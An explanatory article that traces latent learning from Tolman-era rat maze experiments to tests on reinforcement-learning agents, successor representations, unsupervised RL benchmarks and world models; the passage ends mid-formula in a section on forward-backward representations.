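# Latent learning tests for reinforcement-learning agents and language models

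## What a latent learning test is, and the rat experiments it comes from

Latent learning is learning information that has no use at the time and drawing on it later, when a goal makes it useful. Psychologists at Berkeley named the idea and first tested it around 1930, using hungry rats in mazes, during a dispute over whether animals can learn without reward. Artificial intelligence researchers now run experiments with the same structure on reinforcement-learning agents and language models, mostly to find out whether these systems learn the layout of their surroundings or only what their training task requires.

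A latent learning test has three parts. In the exposure phase, the learner encounters information without yet having a goal that requires it. At goal onset, a reward, question or task that requires the information first appears. The experimenter then measures the learner's performance, ideally on its first attempts, before it can learn the same information by practicing with the new goal. For example, a commuter passes such a test if she walks past a locksmith every morning for a year, then loses her keys one evening and goes straight there.

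A latent learning test is stricter than an ordinary memory test or a transfer test. The information brings the learner no reward during exposure, and the learner must later use it, unprompted, on a latent task, which is one it could solve from what it met during exposure but never practised on that material. A memory test would ask the commuter whether there is a locksmith on her street, and she might answer correctly but still fail to think of the shop when she is locked out. A transfer test would have her practise one task and then try a related one, and what carried over might be a skill that the practice had rewarded.

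A learner can fail a latent learning test because it has forgotten the information or because it can't do the task. Careful experimenters therefore add component checks, which are control tests of whether the learner can recall the information and whether it can do the task when given the information at test time. A learner that passes both checks but fails the latent task has the knowledge and the skill but does not combine them.

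These tests are of interest in large part because success would suggest that the learner has a goal-independent world model. A world model is knowledge of how an environment is laid out and what actions do in it, in a form the learner can use to predict and plan. It is goal-independent if the learner can use it for goals other than those it was pursuing when it acquired the knowledge.

### The quarrel over reward

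The dominant theories of the early twentieth century could not easily explain learning without reward. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, defines Edward Thorndike's law of effect as the belief that satisfying rewards are necessary to strengthen habits. On this view, when a rat turns left at a junction and then finds food, the connection between what it saw and smelled there and the left turn grows stronger. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of later work on the same problem, describes the favourite analogy of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

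Tolman, who ran the Berkeley rat laboratory, accepted that motivation matters to learning but rejected the mechanism proposed by the law of effect. In the autobiographical sketch that Ritchie reprints, he complains that the theory has pleasantness "shot at" the animal after it acts, as if from a squirt gun, and then has it reach back to strengthen whichever connections happened to have worked last. He thought that a rat running a maze learns the layout, and he later called what it learns a cognitive map. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, found rival theorists still in heated controversy almost forty years after Thorndike first stated the law.

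### Food that comes late

Hugh Blodgett published the first latent learning experiment in 1929 and coined the term. He ran three groups of hungry rats through an alley maze of six units, one run a day, and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food in the end box every day. The second group found the box empty for six days and found food in it on the seventh. The third group first found food on the third day. Until they found food in the maze, rats in the second and third groups ate in their home cages about two hours after each run, so it is hard to see how the meal could have rewarded any particular turn.

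*Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* (Croake, 1973), a critical review of the literature, reports that while the box stayed empty, the unfed rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they found food there, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had been fed there from the start.

Tolman and C. H. Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more animals and a harder maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it from the eleventh day on. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots running times for 22 days. The always-fed rats improved steadily. The never-fed rats kept making many errors, and the late-fed rats performed like them up to day 11, though Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, points out that both groups improved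 somewhat while running without food. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late-fed rats performed as well as the always-fed rats, and Ormrod notes that they later surpassed them.

The argument depends on comparing the late-fed rats with the always-fed rats. On day 12, after a single rewarded run, the late-fed rats performed like animals that had had eleven. If only rewarded runs taught, they would have performed as the always-fed rats did on day 2, and then improved at the same rate. The never-fed group shows only that errors would have stayed high without food. The always-fed rats' learning curve shows how much a single rewarded run teaches, and one run does not teach nearly enough to account for the drop in errors.

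### Food that nobody wants

The late-fed rats were hungry throughout, so they may already have been looking for food in the maze. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, used rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty. Their maze was a Y with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The rats ate and drank their fill before each session, then made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. They were willing to run because each run ended with a move to a cage with other rats. Then the experimenters made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went to the food side, and the thirsty rats to the water side, more often than expected by chance. Croake adds that Spence and Lippitt set the drive against habit by making rats thirsty if they had favoured the food side in training, and hungry if they had favoured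 the water side.

Tolman thought this was probably the best demonstration of latent learning so far, but when Spence and Lippitt reversed the drives the next day, the rats failed to switch sides. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale ran a similar experiment in a T-maze with an extra turn at the end of each arm, and their rats did switch. Howard Kendler's twelve rats showed no significant preference for the correct side. Neither did Irving Maltzman's, but his rats had to push past the food to reach a companion in a cage beyond each end box, and they may have cared more about the companion than the food.

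Rats showed latent learning less often when they had a strong drive for something else during exposure. In this variant, a thirsty rat runs for water and passes food on the way or in the other arm, and the experimenter later makes it hungry. Spence and Lippitt also tried this, and their rats kept going to the water, as did most rats in other laboratories. Croake sorts the experiments by a scheme from Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review and lists which were positive and which were negative. The counts from his lists are below.

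| Design | Exposure phase | Goal onset | Positive / negative in Croake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late food (Blodgett) | Hungry rats make separate runs through an empty maze | Food appears at the end | 6 / 2 |
| Free exploration | Rats wander in an empty maze for minutes or hours | Food appears, or the rat eats in one end box | 9 / 2 |
| Sated rats (Spence and Lippitt) | Rats pass food and water they do not want | The experimenter withholds food or water | 6 / 2 |
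| Competing drive | Thirsty rats pass food, or hungry rats pass water | The experimenter switches the drive | 6 / 11 |

The counts are rough, and one experiment counted as positive in the free-exploration list had differences in the expected direction that fell short of significance. But the contrast in the last row is clear, and two of the experiments behind it suggest why it arose. Richard Christie found that rats trained hungry could find the water once he made them thirsty, while rats trained thirsty could not find the food once he made them hungry. Edward Walker trained thirsty rats until 95% of them chose the water side, then removed the water and kept running them, still thirsty, for seven days, until they chose the two sides equally. When he then made them hungry, they went to the food significantly often. One reading is that they had known about the food all along, but the habit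 of going for water had masked it. The other is that they learned about it from the extra exposure during those seven days, when about half of their later choices took them to the food side. On either reading, a strong current goal interfered with learning about the food or with using that knowledge. The point also applies to machines, since most artificial systems encounter information while being trained to do something else.

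### What else could explain the drop in errors

Several psychologists thought that these experiments had included an unnoticed reward. The most obvious candidate is removal from the maze. An experimenter who lifts a rat out whenever it reaches the end box may be rewarding it for getting there, an objection Croake raises to one of Spence's later experiments. The objection is weak for the Y-maze, because rats were removed after taking either arm, which gave a hungry rat no reason to prefer the food side. It is a serious objection to Blodgett's design, because the end box there lies at the end of the one correct path.

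In 1931, George Haney gave rats 72 hours of free exploration in a maze over four nights, while a control group spent those nights in a plain rectangular alley. Once food was introduced, the explorers initially made half as many errors as the controls. In 1940, Claude Buxton let rats explore a 12-unit maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at varying points. He then let each hungry rat eat a few bites in the end box before placing it at the start. The rats that had explored could find their way back to the food.

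A subtler objection is that food raises motivation, and that the sudden improvement reveals very little learning. Motivation alone can't explain the improvement, since a rat that runs harder still has to turn the right way. But Meehl and MacCorquodale worked out a version of the objection in which a slight learned preference for the correct turns is enough. Philip Jensen describes it in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957). On the unrewarded runs, the correct turn at each junction builds up a little more habit strength than the turn into the blind alley. When food appears, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food, which multiplies the existing habit strengths. If, to use invented numbers, the correct turn has strength 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, a drive of 1 leaves a gap of 0.1, which the rat's general wandering could hide. A drive of 5 widens the gap to 0.5, and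 errors drop sharply overnight.

The rats' head start could come from a dislike of blind alleys. A dead end confines a rat, and getting out may be a relief. MacCorquodale and Meehl built a replica of Blodgett's maze, let hungry rats explore it without food, and found that the rats still came to avoid the blind alleys. This fits the small improvement in Tolman and Honzik's unfed groups. If this explanation is right, the rats had learned a mild distaste for dead ends before the food came, rather than a map of the maze.

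Jensen tested a related idea, that rats tire of the sights and smells of an alley that has confined them and so avoid it. He let one group of rats explore a large maze for six hours over two days while controls spent the same time in a small one. When the large maze had blind alleys, the explorers did better than the controls once food was introduced. When he closed off the blind alleys during exploration, leaving only the true path, exploring gave no advantage. It also gave none in an open maze of linked hexagons, which had no dead ends and many routes to the food. He concluded that avoidance of blind alleys explains most of the effect. That seems too strong, because the rats in the closed-off condition first met the blind alleys during the test, and Jensen concedes that the design was not clear. A map is also less useful in the open maze, where many routes work. The groups were small too,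 so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

His theory does not explain some other results well. John Seward let rats explore a T-maze with two distinct end boxes and no food for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after a short further exploration, he put each rat directly into one of the boxes, where it found food, and then set it down at the start. Most of the rats went to the side where that box was, while controls that had never explored the maze chose at chance. In another experiment, by Tolman and Henry Gleitman, rats ate equally often in both end boxes of a T-maze. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and shocked it in the other, and put the boxes back. Of 25 rats, 22 avoided the side with the box where they had been shocked. Neither maze had a dead end to avoid, and in the second experiment both arms had been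 rewarded equally. The rats had apparently learned which box was where. This knowledge was fragile, though. When Seward swapped the boxes during exploration for some rats, and covered the alleys with cloth to hide the room from others, both groups chose at chance.

Jensen also objects that Blodgett's design has no proper control group, a problem that no result can answer. When late-fed and always-fed rats are compared after equal numbers of rewarded runs, the late-fed rats have spent more time in the maze, have been handled more, and may differ in hunger. Control rats left in a simple box for the same period would lack experience of running through a maze, and those run through a different maze may learn turns that interfere later. Free exploration avoids this problem because controls can explore something else for the same length of time.

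By then the literature was hard to survey. Thistlethwaite's review listed 76 references, and Jensen counted at least thirty more studies in the six years after it. Looking back in 1973, Croake sided with Tolman, concluding that learning differs from performance and can happen without reward. He gave most weight to the free-exploration experiments because he thought they had removed every possible reinforcement. His conclusion is less persuasive because he explained so many of the failures after the fact, attributing them to dry food instead of wet mash or to rats having too much experience of mazes.

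Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to the simple account most students learn. He considers it an error to claim that the experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, or that the cognitive map is their only explanation. Both reviewers can be largely right. Rats that had explored a maze did better when food appeared than rats that had not, and this result held up well with decent controls. But we can't tell from an error curve how much of what the rats had learned should be called a map.

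### Reinforcement learning and language models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent is in some state (such as its position in a maze), picks an action (such as a turn), and receives a number called the reward along with the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the sum of future rewards, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In the simplest methods, as in Thorndike's account, only reward strengthens an action, so an agent that starts with no preferences and wanders through an empty maze leaves with its policy unchanged. Other methods also record what each action leads to, or which states tend to follow which, and they can do this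 without reward.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the main phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve.

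Information can therefore reach a language model by two routes. In parametric learning, training stores the information in the weights, where it stays after the training text is gone. In in-context learning, the model uses information in its current input, such as a document a user has pasted in, and the weights do not change. The model can't use that information later unless someone supplies it again. A model may reason easily with a sentence in its input but fail to do so when the sentence appeared only in its training data, so a result about one route is weak evidence about the other. This difference has no clean counterpart in the rat experiments.

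### Four questions for every case

The old disputes suggest what to ask of any latent learning test, whether the learner is an animal or a program.

1. Was there really no current goal? Blodgett's rats were hungry, Spence and Lippitt's had company to run to, and all the rats in mazes with blind alleys had something to escape from. A language model in training always has a task, since every token is a prediction to get right. The useful form of the question is whether anything in the exposure phase already rewarded the behaviour that the experimenter measures later.

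2. Did the learner really meet the information? A sated rat may walk past food without noticing it, and an agent that explores badly may never enter the room that matters. A failure then shows a lack of exposure and nothing about latent learning. Component checks help, and so does a record of what the learner actually encountered.

3. Where is the information stored? It may sit in the weights or in the current input, and some agents also keep a separate memory that they can search. Failure to use a fact held in the weights leaves it open whether the same system could use it from its input.

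4. Is there a control without exposure? Haney's and Seward's rats had one, and Blodgett's did not. A capable learner may do well after goal onset simply because it learns fast or guesses well, and the way to find out is to give the same goal to an equally trained learner that never met the information.

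## Three kinds of learner in one small maze

A maze with seven states is enough to show why some reinforcement-learning agents can pass a latent learning test and others can't. The agent starts at S and goes to L or R. From L it enters box A or B, and from R it enters box C or D. The run ends when the agent enters a box. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

In the exposure phase, the agent explores for a long time while every box is empty. The experimenter then places it at R, and it steps into C and receives a reward of 1. The next run begins at S. The agent has never travelled from S to a reward, so it has a reason to choose R only if it combines what it learned while exploring (going right makes C available) with what it just learned (C contains a reward).

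### Learning values alone

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent applies this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

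The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. During exploration every reward and every estimate is 0, so the rule changes nothing. With α at 0.5, the rewarded step from R into C raises that step's estimated value from 0 to 0.5. Both choices at S still have the value 0, so the agent picks between them at random. An agent that had never explored would have the same estimates after the rewarded step, so exploration gave this agent no advantage.

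If the agent happens to go right on the next run, the value of going to R rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and it prefers R from then on. The effect of a reward moves back one step per run. In a maze of 14 junctions, like the one Tolman and Honzik built, the effect would need at least 14 rewarded runs to reach the first junction, whereas their late-fed rats needed only one rewarded run.

### Planning with remembered steps

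The second learner records where each action led and what reward it received. After exploration, its record contains all six transitions of the maze, and after the visit to C it adds the reward of 1. To judge a choice at S, it looks ahead through this record. The most reward it can get from R is 1, so going to R is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going to L is worth 0, so it chooses R on its first run.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, a family of agent designs from around 1990, gets this result without a separate search through the possible routes. Sutton explains in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* that the agent alternates between real and hypothetical steps and applies the same update to both. It generates the hypothetical steps from its learned record of what actions do. Dyna-Q is the version that uses the Q-learning rule. In the seven-state maze,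 a single hypothetical step from S to R would raise the value of that choice to 0.225, and with enough repetitions the value approaches 0.9.

Sutton ran an earlier version of Dyna in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. The agent with 100 hypothetical steps usually took the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. The agent with none had learned only the last step before the goal when it was halfway through its second trip. The experiment shows that planning speeds up learning, but it does not test latent learning as such, because reward was present from the beginning.

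A planner goes wrong when its record is out of date. In another of Sutton's experiments, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found the shortcut, but without the bonus it kept taking the long path.

### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed the successor representation, which lies between the other two. It is a table whose entry M(s, a, j) estimates how often the agent will visit state j after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The estimate assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did when it gathered the experience. The agent learns the table from its own steps:

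M(s, a, j) ← M(s, a, j) + α[I(s′ = j) + γM(s′, a′, j) − M(s, a, j)]

I(s′ = j) is 1 if the next state is j and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent goes on to take. The rule contains no reward, so the table fills up while the maze is empty. When a reward appears, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward at that state and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ M(s, a, j) R(j)

The count starts at the next state, following the definition in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026). Starting it one step earlier would multiply every value at S by 0.9 and would not change any choice.

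Suppose the agent explored evenly, so that it entered C on half of its visits to R. The entry for reaching C after going right from S is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Once C pays 1, going right is worth 0.45 and going left is worth 0, and this learner also chooses R on its first run. (Both this calculation and the planner's assume that one visit is enough to record the full reward. If the agent moved its estimate of the reward only halfway, as the Q-learner does, the two values would be 0.45 for the planner and 0.225 for the successor representation, and both would still choose R.)

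The figure of 0.45 is half the true value of going right for an agent that will now head for C. It is too low because the table averages over the agent's earlier choices at R, when it had no reason to prefer either box. The underestimate does not matter here because the left side gives no reward.

It does harm if the agent explored unevenly. Suppose the agent took A on 90% of its visits to L, but took C on only 10% of its visits to R. Now A gives a reward of 1 and C gives 1.5, and the agent has sampled each once from the adjacent junction. Under the successor representation, going left has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 and going right has a value of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.135, so the agent goes left, toward the smaller reward. The planner computes 0.9 for left and 1.35 for right regardless of how it explored earlier, so it goes right.

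| Learner | Explored evenly; C pays 1 | Explored evenly; A pays 1, C pays 1.5 | Explored unevenly; A pays 1, C pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | L 0, R 0 | L 0, R 0 | L 0, R 0 |
| Planner | L 0, R 0.9 | L 0.9, R 1.35 | L 0.9, R 1.35 |
| Successor representation | L 0, R 0.45 | L 0.45, R 0.675 | L 0.81, R 0.135 |

The agent that explored unevenly does have information about C. If placed at R, it would step into C immediately, because the entry for that step is 1 and the value is 1.5. It chooses wrongly only at S, where the table's entries already reflect the second choices it made while exploring. The reward at C would have to exceed 9 before this agent turned right. The agent built the table without using reward, but the table still depends on how the agent behaved while learning.

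### Tests in people

A change in the layout produces a similar mistake. Suppose the agent has explored the maze evenly, with a reward of 1 at C. The experimenter swaps boxes B and C, then starts the agent at L and at R so that it can discover the swap. The planner corrects its record and goes left from S. The successor learner goes right, because it hasn't walked from S since the swap and its table still has 0.45 for reaching C after a right turn.

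Researchers can use this difference to tell the two apart in living subjects, which they often can't do by changing the reward. Rats and people who had to find detours and shortcuts in an arena behaved more like successor-representation agents than like Q-learners or planners. In a review of research on cognitive maps, Momennejad argues that predictive representations give a neurally plausible account of human behaviour if replay of past experience keeps them up to date. Replay would correct both mistakes in the small maze, because the agent could use remembered steps to update the entries for S based on the choices it would make now.

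It is less clear how people acquire such a table. The update rule above passes information back one state at a time, so a first trip from S through R to C teaches the agent that R leads to C but does not yet connect S with C. Another rule, which uses eligibility traces, updates all recently visited states at once, so the same trip would connect both S and R with C. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) compare the two rules using people's reaction times on successive trials. They note that researchers have often assumed the first rule without testing it against the second.

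### How the manner of exploration changes later learning

If the successor representation depends on habits during exploration, it should predict that some ways of exploring prepare an animal better than others. Ducarouge and Sigaud (2017), in *The Successor Representation as a Model of Behavioural Flexibility*, had already compared it with other learners on data from classical latent learning experiments. Menezes and colleagues studied the manner of exploration itself, to explain results such as those of a 1946 experiment by Karn and Porter. In that experiment, rats whose exploratory runs had ended at the future food site learned faster than rats removed from arbitrary places, and these in turn learned faster than rats that had not explored.

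Menezes and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks, which let the agent work from images as well as location labels. They tested this agent in a 10-by-10 open grid and in a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. Pre-exposed agents ran 50 trials without reward, then 50 in which reaching the goal gave a reward of 5. There were four conditions.

- In targeted pre-exposure, a trial ended when the agent reached the future goal.
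- In continuous pre-exposure, the agent started from various places and wandered until it ran out of steps, even if it passed the goal.
- In mistargeted pre-exposure, which they ran only in the grid, a trial ended at a different location from the later goal.
- In direct learning, the agent had no pre-exposure and met the reward from its first trial.

They counted the steps an agent took to reach the goal and the share of trials on which it got there in time, and averaged both over 30 simulations. Agents learned faster after any of the three kinds of pre-exposure than by direct learning. Targeted agents needed the fewest trials. Mistargeted agents that worked from images did worse at first than every other group, including agents that had never seen the grid, but later overtook the agents that had never seen it. The differences between kinds of pre-exposure were small, and they shrank further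 but did not disappear when the agents chose actions by a different random rule.

Menezes and colleagues also examined the networks at the end of pre-exposure. The predictions of targeted agents resembled those of a fully trained agent more closely than the predictions of continuous agents did, especially near the goal. When the researchers combined these predictions with a reward at the goal, targeted agents assigned higher values to distant locations, because their runs had ended at the goal and their predictions already led there. The same bias that misled the agent in the small maze helps when the later reward is where the agent's habit already leads. It gives the agent a head start on that one goal but doesn't provide a map it could use for any goal.

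For comparison, Menezes and colleagues ran Dyna-DQN, a neural-network version of Dyna-Q, and found no such differences between the kinds of pre-exposure. The small maze would lead us to expect this of a planner. In a further experiment, they added one-way doors to the Tolman maze during pre-exposure, removed them for the rewarded trials, and allowed only 500 steps per trial. Their successor-representation agent then learned the maze, while Dyna-DQN did no better than if it had explored without doors. They conclude that Dyna-DQN had failed to build a model of the transitions during pre-exposure. If so, it is a poor stand-in for a planner with a complete record, and that failure may explain why the kind of pre-exposure made no difference to it.

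A difference in training also complicates the main result. When trials ended at a particular place, the agents repeatedly replayed a step from the goal to itself, to imitate the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. Targeted and continuous agents therefore differed in this extra training as well as in where their runs ended. Without the replays, learning was slower and less stable, although pre-exposed agents in the Tolman maze still improved earlier than direct ones. The comparison between targeted and continuous pre-exposure was not repeated without the replays.

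The other problem is that the control group, the direct learners, started with random networks, while the pre-exposed agents had already learned, among other things, that most places give no reward. Some of the pre-exposed agents' advantage may come from having a better-prepared network rather than from knowing this particular maze. A control group that had explored a different maze would settle this. One of the rat experiments that Menezes and colleagues model had an equivalent, in which naive rats swam in an unrelated basin in another room.

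### What a current goal does to the map

None of these agents had a reward to pursue while exploring. The rats in the competing-drive experiments did, and they showed latent learning least often. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) varies how strongly reward attracts a simulated agent as it explores. The maze is a branching tree with 127 locations and water at one fixed end point. As the agent moves, a neural network learns to predict its next location and the chance of finding water there.

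The agent has two modes. When exploring, it favours actions with the largest expected reduction in its uncertainty. When seeking reward, it follows a map of values built from its reward predictions and recently observed transitions. At each exploratory step, it switches to seeking reward with probability p. After switching, it seeks reward until it reaches the water, and must then explore for seven steps. The researchers changed only p, so differences between agents come from how they sampled the maze.

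The more often agents switched to seeking reward, the worse they predicted transitions across the maze, but they reached water fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. Purely exploratory agents had an accurate model but did not use it to return to the water. Strongly reward-driven agents followed incomplete maps and often failed to predict reward at the right location. The switching rule probably exaggerates their difficulty, since an agent with a bad map can't go back to exploring until it reaches the water.

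Shilova and colleagues then examined the 16 numbers the network uses to encode each predicted transition. They measured whether these codes changed in order as the agent moved deeper into the maze or back out, whether inward and outward moves had distinct codes, and how direct a path the codes traced between the two ends of a trip. Exploratory agents scored better on all three. The same model produced better-organised codes for real mice that had spread their visits more evenly, when trained on their recorded routes. The researchers acknowledge that the mouse result is only an association, because nobody controlled how the mice explored.

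Water was available throughout, so the experiment has no goal onset and can't show latent learning. It does show that a current goal can prevent latent learning by keeping the agent away from most of the maze. It is still unknown whether the well-organised codes would help with a new goal. A follow-up experiment could test this by moving the water to another end point, telling the agent the new location, and timing its first trip there.

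### Why the first attempt matters

The test should measure the first trip because the differences between learners fade quickly. In the evenly explored maze with a reward at C, the planner and the successor-representation agent go right on the first run from S, while the Q-learner does so half the time. A single chance trip through R then gives the Q-learner the same preference. In an average over 50 runs, the three would look nearly alike.

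An agent that fails at first can correct its mistake just as fast. The agent that explored unevenly values going right at 0.135. If it makes two trips through R and enters C each time, the update rule with a learning rate of 0.5 raises this value to 0.74 and then to 1.05, which is higher than any value on the left side. An average over many runs would hide the initial mistake.

In *Phasor Agents*, Trappe (2026) separately reports how often agents reach a goal when it first appears, before any rewarded trial. The agents, which are networks of coupled oscillators, first explored a small grid for 80 episodes with no external reward, though with step costs and in most cases a curiosity signal. Agents that had replayed imagined steps between episodes reached the goal 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for agents without replay. When Trappe scrambled the phase relations in which the network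 stores transitions, success fell to 3.9%. Dyna-Q, which keeps an exact record of past steps, succeeded 65.8% of the time on the same test.

The gap between 39.4% and 6.5% measures the benefit of replay, because both groups had explored. To measure the benefit of exploration, Trappe would have needed agents that could replay but had never been in the grid. He also does not explain how an agent can locate the goal before it has been rewarded there. If the agent is given the location, its success shows that it can plan a route. Otherwise, it must search for the goal, and a higher score could mean only that it covers the grid more efficiently.

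These results come from one preprint by one author, who tuned the settings by hand and did not systematically check how much they affect the results. The code is public, so others can check the results. Until someone does, they are good evidence that replay helped this agent on this task, but weak evidence about oscillator networks or latent learning in general. The case for measuring at goal onset follows from the arithmetic of the small maze, so it does not depend on these results.

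## Reinforcement-learning agents trained without reward and then given a task

Reinforcement-learning researchers often train simulated robots in a way that resembles Blodgett's experiment. The agent first spends a long time in an environment without reward, and only then receives a task there. Researchers do this because an agent that already knows its surroundings should need less practice for each new task. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to compare methods on equal terms.

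### Two million steps without a task

The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. The walker, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, must stand, walk, run or flip. The quadruped, a four-legged robot in three dimensions, must stand, walk, run or jump. A robot arm called Jaco must reach one of four positions.

An agent first trains for up to 2 million steps (one action each) without any task reward. It then gets 100,000 steps to learn one of the tasks, starting from the weights it already has, which is called fine-tuning. Some agents receive exact measurements of the body's position and movement, and others receive only camera images. Laskin and colleagues express overall scores as a percentage of the score an agent reaches after 2 million steps of training on the task itself. They consider the benchmark solved when agents get close to 100%.

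The learning algorithm needs a reward, so each agent computes its own, called an exploration bonus. The benchmark compares eight of these bonuses, from three families, and keeps the rest of the agent the same.

- Knowledge-based bonuses pay for surprise. Under ICM (the Intrinsic Curiosity Module), the agent predicts the next state, and the bonus grows with the squared error of the prediction. A television showing static would keep paying this agent forever, because its next image is unpredictable. Disagreement trains five predictors and pays for the variance among them, which shrinks once all five have seen enough static. RND (random network distillation) pays for errors in predicting the output of a fixed network with random weights.
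- Data-based bonuses, APT and ProtoRL, pay for variety. The bonus grows with the distance between the current state and the most similar states in the agent's memory, or the centres of clusters of such states.
- Competence-based bonuses, DIAYN, SMM and APS, pay for distinguishable skills. Under DIAYN, the agent receives a random skill label and acts, and a second network guesses the label from the states the agent visits. The bonus is higher when the guess is better.

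None of the eight solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40 to 70%. The table gives raw scores on three of the tasks, after the longest pre-training and 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. The agents without pre-training had only the fine-tuning.

| Task | Input | No pre-training | ICM | Disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | Measurements | 748 | 713 | 782 | 828 | 759 |
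| Quadruped, walk | Measurements | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 434 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | Measurements | 72 | 106 | 134 | 101 | 88 |
| Walker, walk | Images | 141 | 274 | 424 | 321 | 35 |
| Quadruped, walk | Images | 151 | 231 | 145 | 294 | 122 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | Images | 23 | 72 | 106 | 39 | 0 |

Some bonuses helped a great deal, especially on the quadruped, but others left the agent worse off than no pre-training. When the input was measurements, agents that started from random weights did about as well as most of the pre-trained ones. In 9 of 18 comparisons, fine-tuned performance stayed flat or fell with longer pre-training. Competence-based bonuses did worst overall. For example, a robot arm pre-trained with one of them, DIAYN, scored 31 on reaching the bottom right, while an arm with no pre-training scored 117.

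### What the agents kept from exploring

Later agents have surpassed these scores. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, attributed the poor results from images to what the agents carried over into the task. An agent in the original benchmark has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Both learn from the novelty bonus. Like the Q-learner in the small maze, the agent learns to estimate future reward but keeps no record of what its actions do. Because its estimates are of future novelty, they are of little use for walking.

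Rajeswar and colleagues instead pre-trained Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences, much as Dyna does. Learning from images, Dreamer scored 28% on the benchmark without pre-training and 77% after pre-training with an existing method called Plan2Explore. The corresponding scores for agents without a world model were 18% and 39%. Rajeswar and colleagues then reached 94% by changing the bonus, discarding the pre-trained critic and planning ahead during fine-tuning. For the arm, they also discarded the actor, because one that had learned to move far from its starting position might keep missing the target.

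Researchers still use the original protocol, for example in *SEMDICE* (2025), which proposes another data-based bonus. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader comparison, covering 24 bonuses in a newer version of Dreamer. Across 25 tasks with simulated bodies, many of the bonuses produced agents that, without any practice directed at the task, matched an agent trained on it. In Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools, the best pre-trained agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score.

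Keller and colleagues call these scores zero-shot, meaning that the agent has had no practice at the task, but part of the agent may already have been learning it during the exploration phase. In their design, task rewards can train a separate reward predictor, actor and critic during that phase, although they can't affect the world model or where the agent explores.

Their adaptation experiment is cleaner because it kept only the world model and the stored experience, and discarded the actor, the critic and the reward predictor. A new actor and critic trained briefly in imagination, then practised in Craftax for 500,000 steps. With the best bonus, which rewards states that are new both in the current episode and over the agent's whole life, the agent scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice, and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Habits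 of movement can't explain this advantage, because the actor was new. Craftax generates a new map for each game, so the agent presumably carried over knowledge of the game's rules and appearance, not of where things are.

### One representation for every reward

Some agents need no practice when given a task. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as acting optimally on any reward function given at test time, without further training, planning or fine-tuning. Touati and Ollivier proposed one of the main methods, forward-backward representations, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

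The method extends the successor representation, whose weakness in the small maze was that it assumed the agent would go on behaving as it had while exploring. A forward-backward agent learns a whole family of policies π_z and predicts future visits under each. The label z is a list of d numbers. The prediction has this form:

M(s, a, z, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

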